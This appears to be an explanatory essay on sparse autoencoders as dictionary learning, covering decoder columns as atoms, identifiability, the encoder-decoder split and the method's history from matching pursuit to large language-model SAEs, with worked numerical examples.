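# Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning: what the decoder's columns are and whether they recover a model's features

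## How a linear decoder turns columns into dictionary atoms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. Its encoder turns a vector of activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Its decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of the original vector. The decoder is typically linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a fixed vector, then sums the results and a constant offset. The fixed vectors are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix.

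Dictionary learning, an older method from neuroscience and signal processing, models data with the same sum. Its practitioners call the fixed vectors *atoms*, the matrix that holds them the *dictionary*, and the list of weights the *code*. The columns of an SAE's decoder are therefore the atoms of a dictionary. This follows from the algebra, but people dispute whether the atoms match anything that the larger network uses. SAE papers blur the two questions a little by calling an atom a "feature" (some write "latent" or "concept"). Here "atom" means a column of the decoder, and "true feature" means a direction the data was actually built from.

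### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. SAEs are trained on these vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer using the activations of 512 neurons, so each activation vector is a point in 512-dimensional space. They trained SAEs on about 8 billion of these vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 atoms. All but the smallest dictionaries are *overcomplete*, meaning they have more atoms than the space has dimensions.

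A sum of fixed directions is only a good account of the network if the network builds its activations that way. The assumption that it does goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

x ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + ρ₃w₃ + …

Each ρ is the strength of some property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", and each w is a direction that is the same for every input. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from the strengths to the activation vector, to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that recognising French can take any amount of non-linear computation.

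There is some direct evidence for this kind of additivity. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, took a vision network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, added them, and compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Over ten further examples the match clearly beat a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding up raw pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are not many, though, and there are awkward cases. Shi and colleagues review work that found days and months laid out around circles in two-dimensional subspaces, and a circle is hard to read as one property with one strength. (Whether such a circle is a single curved feature or several correlated straight ones is still in dispute.)

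Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. At most n directions in n-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so if there are more than n, some overlap, and a readout along one of those picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more of them, with some interference.

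A high-dimensional space can hold many more vectors than it has dimensions with little overlap between them. For 131,072 unit vectors in 512 dimensions, a standard bound that Shi and colleagues give requires only that some pair have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.04 in absolute value, which is close to perpendicular. If real networks use this to represent more features than they have dimensions, a dictionary with only as many atoms as dimensions can't list them all, which is why sparse autoencoders use very wide dictionaries.

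### The equations, side by side

The SAE of Bricken and colleagues consists of two lines:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector, z is the code, and x̂ (read "x-hat") is the reconstruction. The encoder's weight matrix W has one row per atom, and the decoder's weight matrix D has one column per atom. The vectors b and c are biases, which are constant offsets learned during training. ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A popular alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active atoms in advance.

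Training adjusts all of these parameters to make the following loss small, averaged over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the L1 of the code, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. L0, the number of non-zero weights, measures sparsity more directly, but it changes only in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. A TopK autoencoder can omit the penalty because its encoder already caps L0 at k.

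Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, with the vector's entries as weights. So the decoder's line unpacks to

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

where d₁ to d_K are the K columns of D. Most of the z's are zero, and the sum for any one input has only a handful of terms. Bricken and colleagues say plainly that the decomposition is not new and that dictionary learning has long used it. The bias is no obstacle to the comparison either. As Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, note, one can fold b into the dictionary as an extra column whose weight is always 1, and classical work often avoided it altogether by centring the data first.

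Dictionary learning poses its problem as follows. Given many vectors x, find the dictionary D, the offset b *and a code z for every single x* that together minimise the average of

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is exactly the SAE's loss, but an SAE restricts z. In dictionary learning the codes are free variables, and a solver looks for the best z for each input separately, typically by repeating a small correction step many times. (With D held constant, this inner problem is called sparse coding.) In an SAE, z must be the encoder's output from a single pass. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, adds the constraint z = ReLU(Wx + c) to the dictionary-learning problem and gets back the ordinary SAE. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE this way, as the sparse-coding objective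 solved with a restricted way of finding codes.

The restriction can only raise the training loss, since the encoder may miss the best code. Bricken and colleagues accepted it because the SAE scales to billions of data points, and because they worried that a stronger solver might find structure that the language model cannot extract from its own activations.

### Three atoms in a plane

A small example shows most of what follows. Take a two-dimensional activation space, no bias, and a dictionary of three atoms, each of length 1:

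d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The table lists four candidate codes for it.

| Code (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Rebuilt vector | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.8 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | 3 | 2.4 |
| (1.2, 1.6, 2) | (2.4, 3.2) | 3 | 4.8 |

The first three codes all rebuild the vector perfectly, as do infinitely many others that use any amount s of the third atom, 1.2 − 0.6s of the first and 1.6 − 0.8s of the second. Reconstruction error is zero for all of these codes, but their sparsity differs. As long as no weight is negative, L1 is 2.8 − 0.4s, so it falls steadily until s reaches 2 and only the third atom is left. L0 is also lowest there, but it is partly luck that the two measures agree on the best code. They rank the other two codes differently, since the three-atom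 code has a higher L0 than the two-atom code but a lower L1.

(An L1 penalty would not return a weight of exactly 2, as it happens. The cheapest code under the loss above puts a weight of 2 − λ/2 on the third atom, because shaving a little off the weight saves more in penalty than it costs in error. Shi and colleagues describe this downward bias and a design, the Gated SAE, whose inventors built it to get rid of it.)

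The fourth row is there because of a common mistake. Its entries are the dot products of the vector with each atom, and it is tempting to take a dot product for the amount of that atom in the vector. Yet the dot products rebuild a vector twice as long as the right one. For unit-length atoms and an exact reconstruction, the relation is

dᵢ · x = zᵢ + (the sum, over every other atom j, of (dᵢ · dⱼ) zⱼ)

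This is a special case of the readout equation in Shi and colleagues, who call the first part signal and the second part cross-talk. Under the code (0, 0, 2), the first atom has weight 0, but its dot product with the vector is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, all of it cross-talk from the third atom. Under the code (1.2, 1.6, 0), the third atom has weight 0, but its dot product with the vector is 2. A dot product depends only on the vector and one atom, so it is the same whichever code is right. Dot products and code weights coincide only when all the atoms are mutually perpendicular, which is impossible in an overcomplete dictionary.

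### Order, scale and sign

No amount of data can determine some properties of a dictionary. The trivial example is the order of its atoms, since shuffling the columns of D and the entries of z in the same way leaves the sum unchanged. Two training runs can learn the same atoms in different orders, so atom 17 in one may be atom 4,002 in the other, and anyone comparing the runs has to match the atoms first.

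Making an atom ten times longer and its weight ten times smaller leaves their product unchanged. In the example, the third atom could be (6, 8) with a weight of 0.2, which gives the same reconstruction but lowers the L1 norm from 2 to 0.2. As the atoms get longer and their weights shrink to match, the penalty approaches zero, while every code keeps the same number of active atoms. If column length has no limit, training can therefore lower the L1 penalty without making the codes any sparser.

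Training can lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the columns to compensate. The usual remedy is to fix every column at length 1, as Bricken and colleagues did. The alternative is to multiply each weight by the length of its column before penalising it, so that lengthening the column doesn't lower the penalty. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same best solutions up to rescaling, though the second is easier to optimise. TopK avoids the problem because it limits the number of non-zero weights, regardless of their size. Column length is still arbitrary under TopK, so weights on different atoms are comparable only after choosing a convention for it.

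The remaining freedom is each atom's sign. If codes can be negative, flipping the signs of both an atom and its weight leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore treats two dictionaries as equivalent when they differ only in the order and signs of their atoms. Standard ReLU and TopK encoders output only non-negative weights, which fixes the sign.

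Requiring non-negative codes fixes each atom's sign, but the dictionary may then need more atoms. Take the vector (−1.2, −1.6), the mirror image of the one above. A signed code can represent it by giving the third atom a weight of −2, but no non-negative combination of the three atoms comes close, so the dictionary needs a fourth atom, (−0.6, −0.8), the opposite of the third. Zhu and colleagues argue that this happens to any concept with two poles, such as male and female, so that one axis in the network becomes two atoms in the dictionary. Their fix, AbsTopK, keeps the k weights that are largest in absolute value. They show one atom of an AbsTopK SAE taking positive weights on "man" and negative weights on "woman", and across four language models they report lower reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels they tried. Nelson and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that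 two opposite atoms have the highest possible absolute cosine similarity, while theorems about when a dictionary is unique tend to require that similarity to be low.

A pair of opposite atoms isn't always an artefact, though. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, two unrelated features sometimes occupied opposite ends of one line. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which a single number stores two on-off features as +1 and −1, and a ReLU recovers both correctly unless they are on at the same time. A pair of opposite atoms in a trained SAE could therefore be an artefact or two unrelated features, and we can't tell which from the geometry of the dictionary.

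### Why only sparsity can choose a dictionary

Order, scale and sign are harmless, because nobody's interpretation of an atom hangs on them. There is a much larger freedom that is not harmless. Let M be any invertible K × K matrix. Then

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary DM, with codes M⁻¹z, rebuilds every data point exactly as well as D does with codes z. The columns of DM are mixtures of the original atoms. If the original atoms meant "French" and "dog", the new ones might mean "French minus half of dog" and so on.

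For example, we can keep the first two atoms of the three-atom dictionary and replace the third with d₃ − ½d₁ − ½d₂, which is (0.1, 0.3). Wherever the old code had an amount t of the third atom, the new code has t of the replacement and an extra t/2 of each of the other two. The vector (1.2, 1.6), whose code was (0, 0, 2), now has the code (1, 1, 2), since 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Requiring non-negative codes and unit-length atoms doesn't rule out the new dictionary, because non-negative codes stay non-negative and the replacement atom can be rescaled to length 1. But the new code is less sparse. The vector used to need one atom and now needs three, and the L1 norm of its code (after the rescaling) rises from 2 to about 2.6.

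Reconstruction error alone therefore can't show which of these dictionaries is right. In Klindt and colleagues' account, theory about trained networks implies only that activations are some linear function of the underlying variables, and sparse coding is needed to identify those variables. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) likewise gives uniqueness as the reason for requiring a sparse code. The only matrices M that preserve the sparsity of every possible code are those that reorder, rescale or flip the atoms, which are the harmless changes described earlier.

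This is encouraging, but it establishes only that mixing the atoms makes *some* codes denser. Whether the average density over a data set increases depends on which codes occur in it, and the theorems that guarantee a unique dictionary require conditions on those codes. The argument also relies on the network using the sparser of two dictionaries, which algebra can't prove.

### Encoder rows and decoder columns

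Each atom in an SAE has two vectors, its column in D and its row in W. The encoder multiplies the row by the input to determine how strongly the atom fires. Both vectors are in the same space, and early autoencoders often forced them to be equal, although they have different functions.

Zhu and colleagues show that the encoder's form comes from one step of proximal gradient descent, a standard algorithm, applied to sparse coding with all weights starting at zero. The step moves the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, then applies a rule that favours sparsity. With a step size of 1, the move sets each atom's weight to its dot product with x − b, so each encoder row is the corresponding decoder column. The rule depends on the penalty. For non-negative codes with an L1 penalty, it subtracts a threshold and sets anything negative to zero, which is a ReLU with a bias. With a hard cap on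 L0, it is TopK. For the vector (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the last and gives the correct code, while a ReLU with a small threshold leaves all three atoms active.

An SAE takes this single step and puts a freely trainable matrix W in place of the transposed dictionary, which lets training correct for some of the cross-talk. Suppose the data in the plane are always a positive multiple of one atom at a time. For the first atom, (1, 0), a better row than (1, 0) is (1, −0.75). On (1.2, 1.6) it gives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, as it should. On multiples of (0, 1) it gives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero, and on t times (1, 0) it still gives t. The row has tilted away from the neighbouring atom, and its cosine similarity with its own column is down to 0.8. The column meanwhile has to stay at (1, 0), since any other column would rebuild the wrong vector.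 (The third atom has no such row. It lies between the other two, and a row that responds to it must respond to at least one of them as well, which is a small instance of what a one-pass encoder cannot compute.)

In trained SAEs, encoder rows also tilt away from their decoder columns. Bricken and colleagues found three atoms for different kinds of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The atoms' columns were very similar, but their encoder rows were further apart. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported that he had replicated the method on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between row and column. He explains that the row serves to detect a feature with as little interference as possible, while the column serves to approximate the feature's direction, regardless of interference.

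Researchers label an atom by looking at the texts on which it fires, which describes the behaviour of its encoder row, but they use its decoder column to intervene on the model. To remove an atom's contribution, Bricken and colleagues subtracted zᵢdᵢ from the activation vector and ran the rest of the model on the result. To steer a model towards something, researchers add a multiple of dᵢ instead. Only the reconstruction loss connects the two vectors, so a good label for when an atom fires is some evidence of what its column will do to the model, but researchers still have to test the intervention.

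### What linearity buys, and what it costs

All of this depends on the decoder being linear. Atom i then contributes exactly zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction on every input, whichever other atoms are active, so its direction never changes. One can therefore list the atoms, compare two dictionaries column by column, or remove one term from the sum without changing the others.

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from a purely linear decoder, arguing that meanings don't always add. "Starbucks" means something other than "star" plus "coffee", but a linear decoder with those two atoms produces the same reconstruction for the company as for a text that happens to mention a star and a coffee. Their decoder keeps the linear sum and adds terms for products of two and three weights, so a pair of active atoms i and j also contributes zᵢzⱼ times a direction belonging to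 the pair. Across four language models, the resulting codes predicted labelled properties of the text with F1 scores about 8% higher on average, with comparable reconstruction error.

As Koromilas and colleagues grant, a linear decoder can also represent Starbucks by using a separate atom, but it can't represent how that atom is related to the other two. Their decoder makes the connection visible, but the effect of increasing the "coffee" weight then depends on what else is active. There is no longer a single vector to add for steering, and subtracting zᵢdᵢ leaves behind every product term involving atom i.

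A fully non-linear decoder has no atoms. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) replaced the single decoder matrix with a network that has a hidden layer, and got better reconstructions than with a linear decoder. To solve the scale problem, the method keeps the variance of each code entry above a fixed threshold instead of normalising the decoder's columns, so the codes cannot shrink to nothing. Each code entry still affects the output, but its effect changes from input to input, so no single matrix column can represent it.

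## How sparse coding and dictionary learning reached language models

Researchers used sparse sums of atoms long before anyone applied them to a neural network's activations. In the early 1990s they worked mostly on sounds and images, and they built their dictionaries from formulas. They knew the atoms in advance, so the open problem was finding a good code.

### Finding codes in a fixed dictionary

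One can write a signal of n samples as a sum of n sine waves or n wavelets (short wiggles at different positions and scales). With exactly n independent atoms, each signal has only one code. If a recording contains both a steady hum and a click, sine waves describe the hum in one term but need many for the click, while single-sample spikes do the opposite. Merging the sine waves and spikes gives an overcomplete dictionary that can describe both sounds in few terms, but every signal then has infinitely many codes. Davis, Mallat and Zhang point out in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (1994) that finding the best code is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

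Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, settled for a good code instead of the best one. Their algorithm, matching pursuit, adds one atom at a time:

1. Start with the whole signal as the residual, the part that the code doesn't yet explain.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value.
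3. Give that atom a weight equal to its dot product (for atoms of length 1), and subtract the weighted atom from the residual.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough or the code has as many atoms as one will allow.

The following run uses the earlier three-atom dictionary, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (1, 1).

| Step | Residual | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Atom picked | Weight |
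|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.4 | d₃ | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.16, −0.12, 0 | d₁ | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0, −0.12) | 0, −0.12, −0.096 | d₂ | −0.12 |

The resulting code, (0.16, −0.12, 1.4), reconstructs the signal exactly, but it uses three atoms where any two would do. The algorithm picked the third atom first because it was the best single match, and the next two steps correct the remaining error. If the atoms are mutually perpendicular, this can't happen, and m steps recover a signal made of m atoms exactly.

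With overlapping atoms, the clean-up may never end. Without the second atom in the example, matching pursuit alternates between the other two forever, and each step after the first leaves a residual 60% as long as the one before. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) gives a similar two-atom case and a remedy. After each pick, the orthogonal version recomputes the weights of all the atoms picked so far by least squares, so the residual is perpendicular to all of them. On (1, 1) it picks the third atom and then the first, refits their weights to 1.25 and 0.25, and finishes in two steps. Which version needs less computation depends on the signal. On one test signal, the orthogonal version needed three to eight times as much as plain matching pursuit to reach a given error. On another, which three atoms could rebuild exactly, plain matching pursuit needed about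 twenty times as much as the orthogonal version.

In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) credited Mallat and Zhang with the terms "atom" and "dictionary", but objected that matching pursuit applies a simple rule repeatedly with no overall goal. They proposed basis pursuit, which selects the code with the lowest L1 among all the codes that rebuild the signal exactly. An older method minimised the sum of the *squared* weights instead, which takes only simple linear algebra but spreads the weight over nearly every atom that overlaps the signal. For the vector (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third atom, minimising the squared weights gives the code (0.6, 0.8, 1), while minimising L1 gives (0, 0, 2).

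Basis pursuit is a criterion that different algorithms can optimise. Chen and colleagues split each weight into a positive and a negative part, which turns the problem into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem with well-developed solvers. The programs were large for the time. For a signal of 8,192 samples and one of their wavelet dictionaries, the constraint matrix was 8,192 by 212,992.

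Basis pursuit gave better codes than matching pursuit on several signals where the right answer was known. One signal consisted of two sine waves very close in frequency. Matching pursuit began with a frequency in between, then made a long series of alternating corrections and never found the pair. Basis pursuit found both. On another signal, built from six atoms, matching pursuit got the spike and the sine wave roughly right but confused four neighbouring wavelet atoms, while basis pursuit identified all six. Chen and colleagues also describe worst cases, including a signal constructed by Ronald DeVore and Vladimir Temlyakov. Ten atoms rebuild it exactly, but matching pursuit runs forever on it, with an error that falls only as one over the square root of the number of steps. Chen found a similar case for the orthogonal version, which picks all 1,014 wrong atoms before the first of the ten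 right ones. Chen and colleagues admit that these cases are artificial, though the signal with two sine waves is not so different in kind.

For noisy signals, Chen and colleagues allowed an inexact match and minimised the squared error plus a multiple of the coefficients' L1 norm. ReLU SAEs still use this loss, but they learn the dictionary, which Chen and colleagues held fixed.

### Atoms learned from photographs

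A formula for the atoms helps only if somebody already understands what the signals are made of. In *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling*, Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad contrast using a formula with learning the atoms from examples.

The best-known early case of learning a dictionary came from neuroscience. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to light in a small region of the visual field, at a particular orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested whether sparseness alone could explain these properties. They took ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest, filtered them to even out coarse and fine structure, and cut out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They treated each patch as a vector of 256 numbers and learned 192 atoms,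 each of which can also be viewed as a small picture.

Their loss was squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the code. They tried three penalties, including L1, and got similar results. A solver computed the code for each patch from scratch, and after every 100 patches they adjusted the atoms slightly to reduce the average loss. The atoms started out random, and the dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates.

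Nearly all the atoms became small oriented patterns, each confined to one part of the patch and tuned to a particular scale. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, instead gives patterns that cover the whole patch, most of which resemble no known cell. The atoms matched simple cells fairly well, but not closely. They spanned 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency on average, against about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2.

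Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving the information in the image and keeping the code sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This doesn't show that the cortex minimises this loss, and they note that several other algorithms based on similar principles could probably reach the same result. Their work did not explain direction selectivity or the strongly non-linear cells further along the visual pathway. They didn't find the result surprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structure.

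They also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts, which were single pixels, gratings, or overlapping striped patches that fade at the edges. In each case the learned atoms matched the parts. The parts of a photograph aren't known in advance, so they could compare the atoms learned from natural images only with cells.

This dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so by a simple count it was not overcomplete, although the filter had damped the finest detail and the patches effectively varied in fewer than 256 dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When atoms overlap, a sparse code includes only those needed for a given image, so an atom's weight depends on how well its neighbours fit and is no longer a linear function of the input. They proposed this as an explanation for the weak non-linearities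 that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

### Alternating between codes and atoms

In dictionary learning, solving for the weights and atoms together is hard because the loss depends on their product. Olshausen and Field's procedure instead alternates between finding a sparse code for each example with the atoms fixed and adjusting the atoms to reduce the error with the codes fixed. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) compare this to K-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each data point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. K-means is the extreme case in which every code has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1.

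Alternating between updating the codes and updating the dictionary does not raise the loss if each step minimizes it with the other part held fixed, but the process can get stuck at a poor solution. A poor early dictionary leads to poor codes, and the next dictionary is then fitted to those codes.

Small gradient steps also make the dictionary half slow. Kjersti Engan and colleagues replaced them in 1999 with the method of optimal directions, which jumps straight to the dictionary with the lowest error for the current codes. If the columns of X are the examples and the columns of Z are their codes, that dictionary is

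D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹

with each column then rescaled to length 1. This is ordinary least squares with the atoms as the unknowns. Suppose an atom currently points along (0.8, 0.6), and the examples that use it, and no other atom, are (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). Their weights are the dot products, 0.96 and 1.92. The formula gives about 1.04 × (0.6, 0.8), so after rescaling the atom lies exactly along the data, in a single update. For the codes, Engan used variants of matching pursuit, among other solvers, since finding the best code is intractable. Aharon and colleagues observe that Olshausen and Field's update, repeated indefinitely with small steps and the codes held still, would end at the same dictionary.

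K-SVD updates one atom at a time together with that atom's weights, instead of holding the codes fixed while the atoms change. For each atom, it takes the examples that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them, and finds the one direction and set of weights that best fit the remainder. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives this fit directly, so a round with K atoms takes K decompositions. Examples that weren't using the atom keep their zero weight, so the update can't make any code denser. Aharon and colleagues credit the joint update with faster convergence.

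Both methods go through the whole training set for every update of the dictionary. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) avoided this in *Online Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*. In the formula above, the data appear only in XZᵀ and ZZᵀ, whose sizes don't depend on the number of examples. Their algorithm codes a few examples at a time, adds their contributions to running totals of these two matrices, adjusts the atoms, and can then discard the examples. They used it to remove text from a 12-megapixel photograph.

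Removing text is typical of what engineers wanted from a dictionary at the time. Aharon and colleagues list compression, noise removal and filling in missing parts of images among the uses. They assume that some dictionary generated the examples, and they test K-SVD on synthetic data as well as on images. But for most of these uses it didn't matter much whether the assumption held, because a dictionary can be excellent for cleaning up photographs without being the one that generated them.

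### Replacing the solver with an encoder

Online learning made training cheaper, but coding a new input still meant running a solver. That was too slow for object recognition, where a program has to code a great many patches per image. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) therefore trained an encoder alongside the dictionary, in a method they called predictive sparse decomposition. Its loss has one more term than before:

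‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − f(x)‖²

f(x) is the encoder's one-pass prediction of the code. During training a solver still finds z, but the last term pulls z towards codes the encoder can predict, while the encoder learns to predict z. The encoder's limits also affect the atoms, because a dictionary whose best codes are hard to predict has a high loss. After training, one can discard the solver and use f(x) alone.

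Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, built an encoder from iterative thresholding, an algorithm that solves for the sparse code. They ran it for a small, fixed number of steps and trained the matrices in those steps so that the output came close to the fully solved code. The first step of iterative thresholding has the form of an SAE encoder.

The autoencoder with no solver at any stage comes from a related line of neural network research. Andrew Ng's lecture notes on the sparse autoencoder, written for a Stanford course around 2011, describe a network that reconstructs its input through a hidden layer, with a penalty that grows as each hidden unit's average activation moves away from a small target such as 0.05. When the network is trained on image patches, its hidden units become edge detectors, much like Olshausen and Field's atoms. Because the penalty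 applies to averages over the training set, it keeps each unit inactive on most inputs but doesn't directly limit how many units are active on any one input.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, directly limited the number of active units. Their encoder multiplies the input by the transposed decoder matrix, then applies the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. They presented the method as an approximation to a sparse coding algorithm. Researchers adopted the TopK rule for SAEs on language models eleven years later.

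### From word vectors to transformer layers

Dictionary learning reached language through word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that represented each word in language systems before transformers. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) applied dictionary learning to existing word vectors and got codes that were longer and much sparser than the originals. They also had people pick the odd word out of lists drawn from a single dimension, and people did better with the sparse codes. This was an early version of how researchers now judge SAE atoms, by checking whether a person can see what an atom's inputs have in common, a test that has no counterpart in compression.

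Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They ran K-SVD on word vectors, learning about 2,000 atoms and using at most five to represent each word. For "tie" they found separate atoms for clothing and for sports results. If their argument is right, the algorithm was finding atoms already present in the word vectors.

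In *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun, extended dictionary learning from word vectors to the layers of BERT, a transformer language model that gives the same word a different vector in each context. They still used a solver to find the code for each vector. Atoms most active in early layers tended to distinguish the meanings of single words, while those most active in later layers tended to follow sentence patterns and longer-range structure.

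The earlier work did not explain why a transformer's activations should be sparse sums. The superposition hypothesis of 2022 gave a reason, because superposition works only if few features are active at once. Late that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an interim report on SAEs they had trained with an L1 penalty. The SAEs recovered known directions from artificial data, but early results on a small language model were less clear. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, then applied the method to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. By an automated score, the SAEs' atoms were easier to interpret than individual neurons or directions from principal component analysis.

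At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues had first considered removing superposition from the language model itself. They trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case only one. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

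"Towards Monosemanticity" applied dictionary learning to a trained language model. It reported significant overfitting with several classical methods and instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which it called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". One reason was that SAEs scale well. The other was a concern that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself can't access. Exact recovery of a sparse code is NP-hard, and a language model's layers don't solve NP-hard problems. An SAE's encoder has nearly the same form as the model's MLP layers, so its ability to recover features should be similar to theirs.

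The argument from scale is hard to dispute for the solvers of 2023. The argument from weakness rests on an analogy that fits the one-layer transformer Bricken and colleagues studied better than it fits a deep model, where dozens of later layers could together extract what a single encoder pass misses. It also shows how much the aim had changed. Someone compressing images would not reject a solver for being too good at finding sparse codes, but Bricken and colleagues wanted the features that the network itself can use. They spent some time looking for a single metric, comparable to a test loss, that would measure whether they had found those features, but they did not find one. They were agnostic about whether models are really composed of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the similarity of atoms across different models favoured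 the former.

They trained several dictionaries and analysed one with 4,096 atoms in most detail. Some atoms stopped firing during training, which wasted capacity, so the researchers periodically reset these atoms' encoder weights to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### Millions of atoms, and solvers again

In 2024 the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million atoms on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million atoms on GPT-4 activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models.

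Much of the technical work went into making the encoder work well at that size. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about 65% of the atoms never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues used the TopK rule, initialized the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary, and added a second loss that trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the active ones miss. As Shi and colleagues observe, this puts more of the dictionary to use, but it doesn't show whether the revived atoms correspond to features of the model. A fixed k also gives every input the same number of atoms, however complicated it is. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed later in the year, sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more atoms.

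Matching pursuit returned in three papers from 2025. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* has no learned encoder. Its dictionary consists of activation vectors taken from the language model, and for each new vector a matching pursuit solver picks atoms one by one up to a fixed L0. This removes most of the training, but there is less reason to expect each atom to represent a single feature, because a stored activation vector is presumably itself a sum of several. *From Flat to Hierarchical* and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* keep a learned dictionary and build matching pursuit into the encoder, so each choice of atom depends on what the previous atoms left unexplained.

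In 2026 Nelson and colleagues aimed to unify SAEs with classical dictionary learning in theory and practice, comparing them with basis pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and K-SVD. The one-pass encoder is still used, for instance in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

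## Four views of what the learned atoms are

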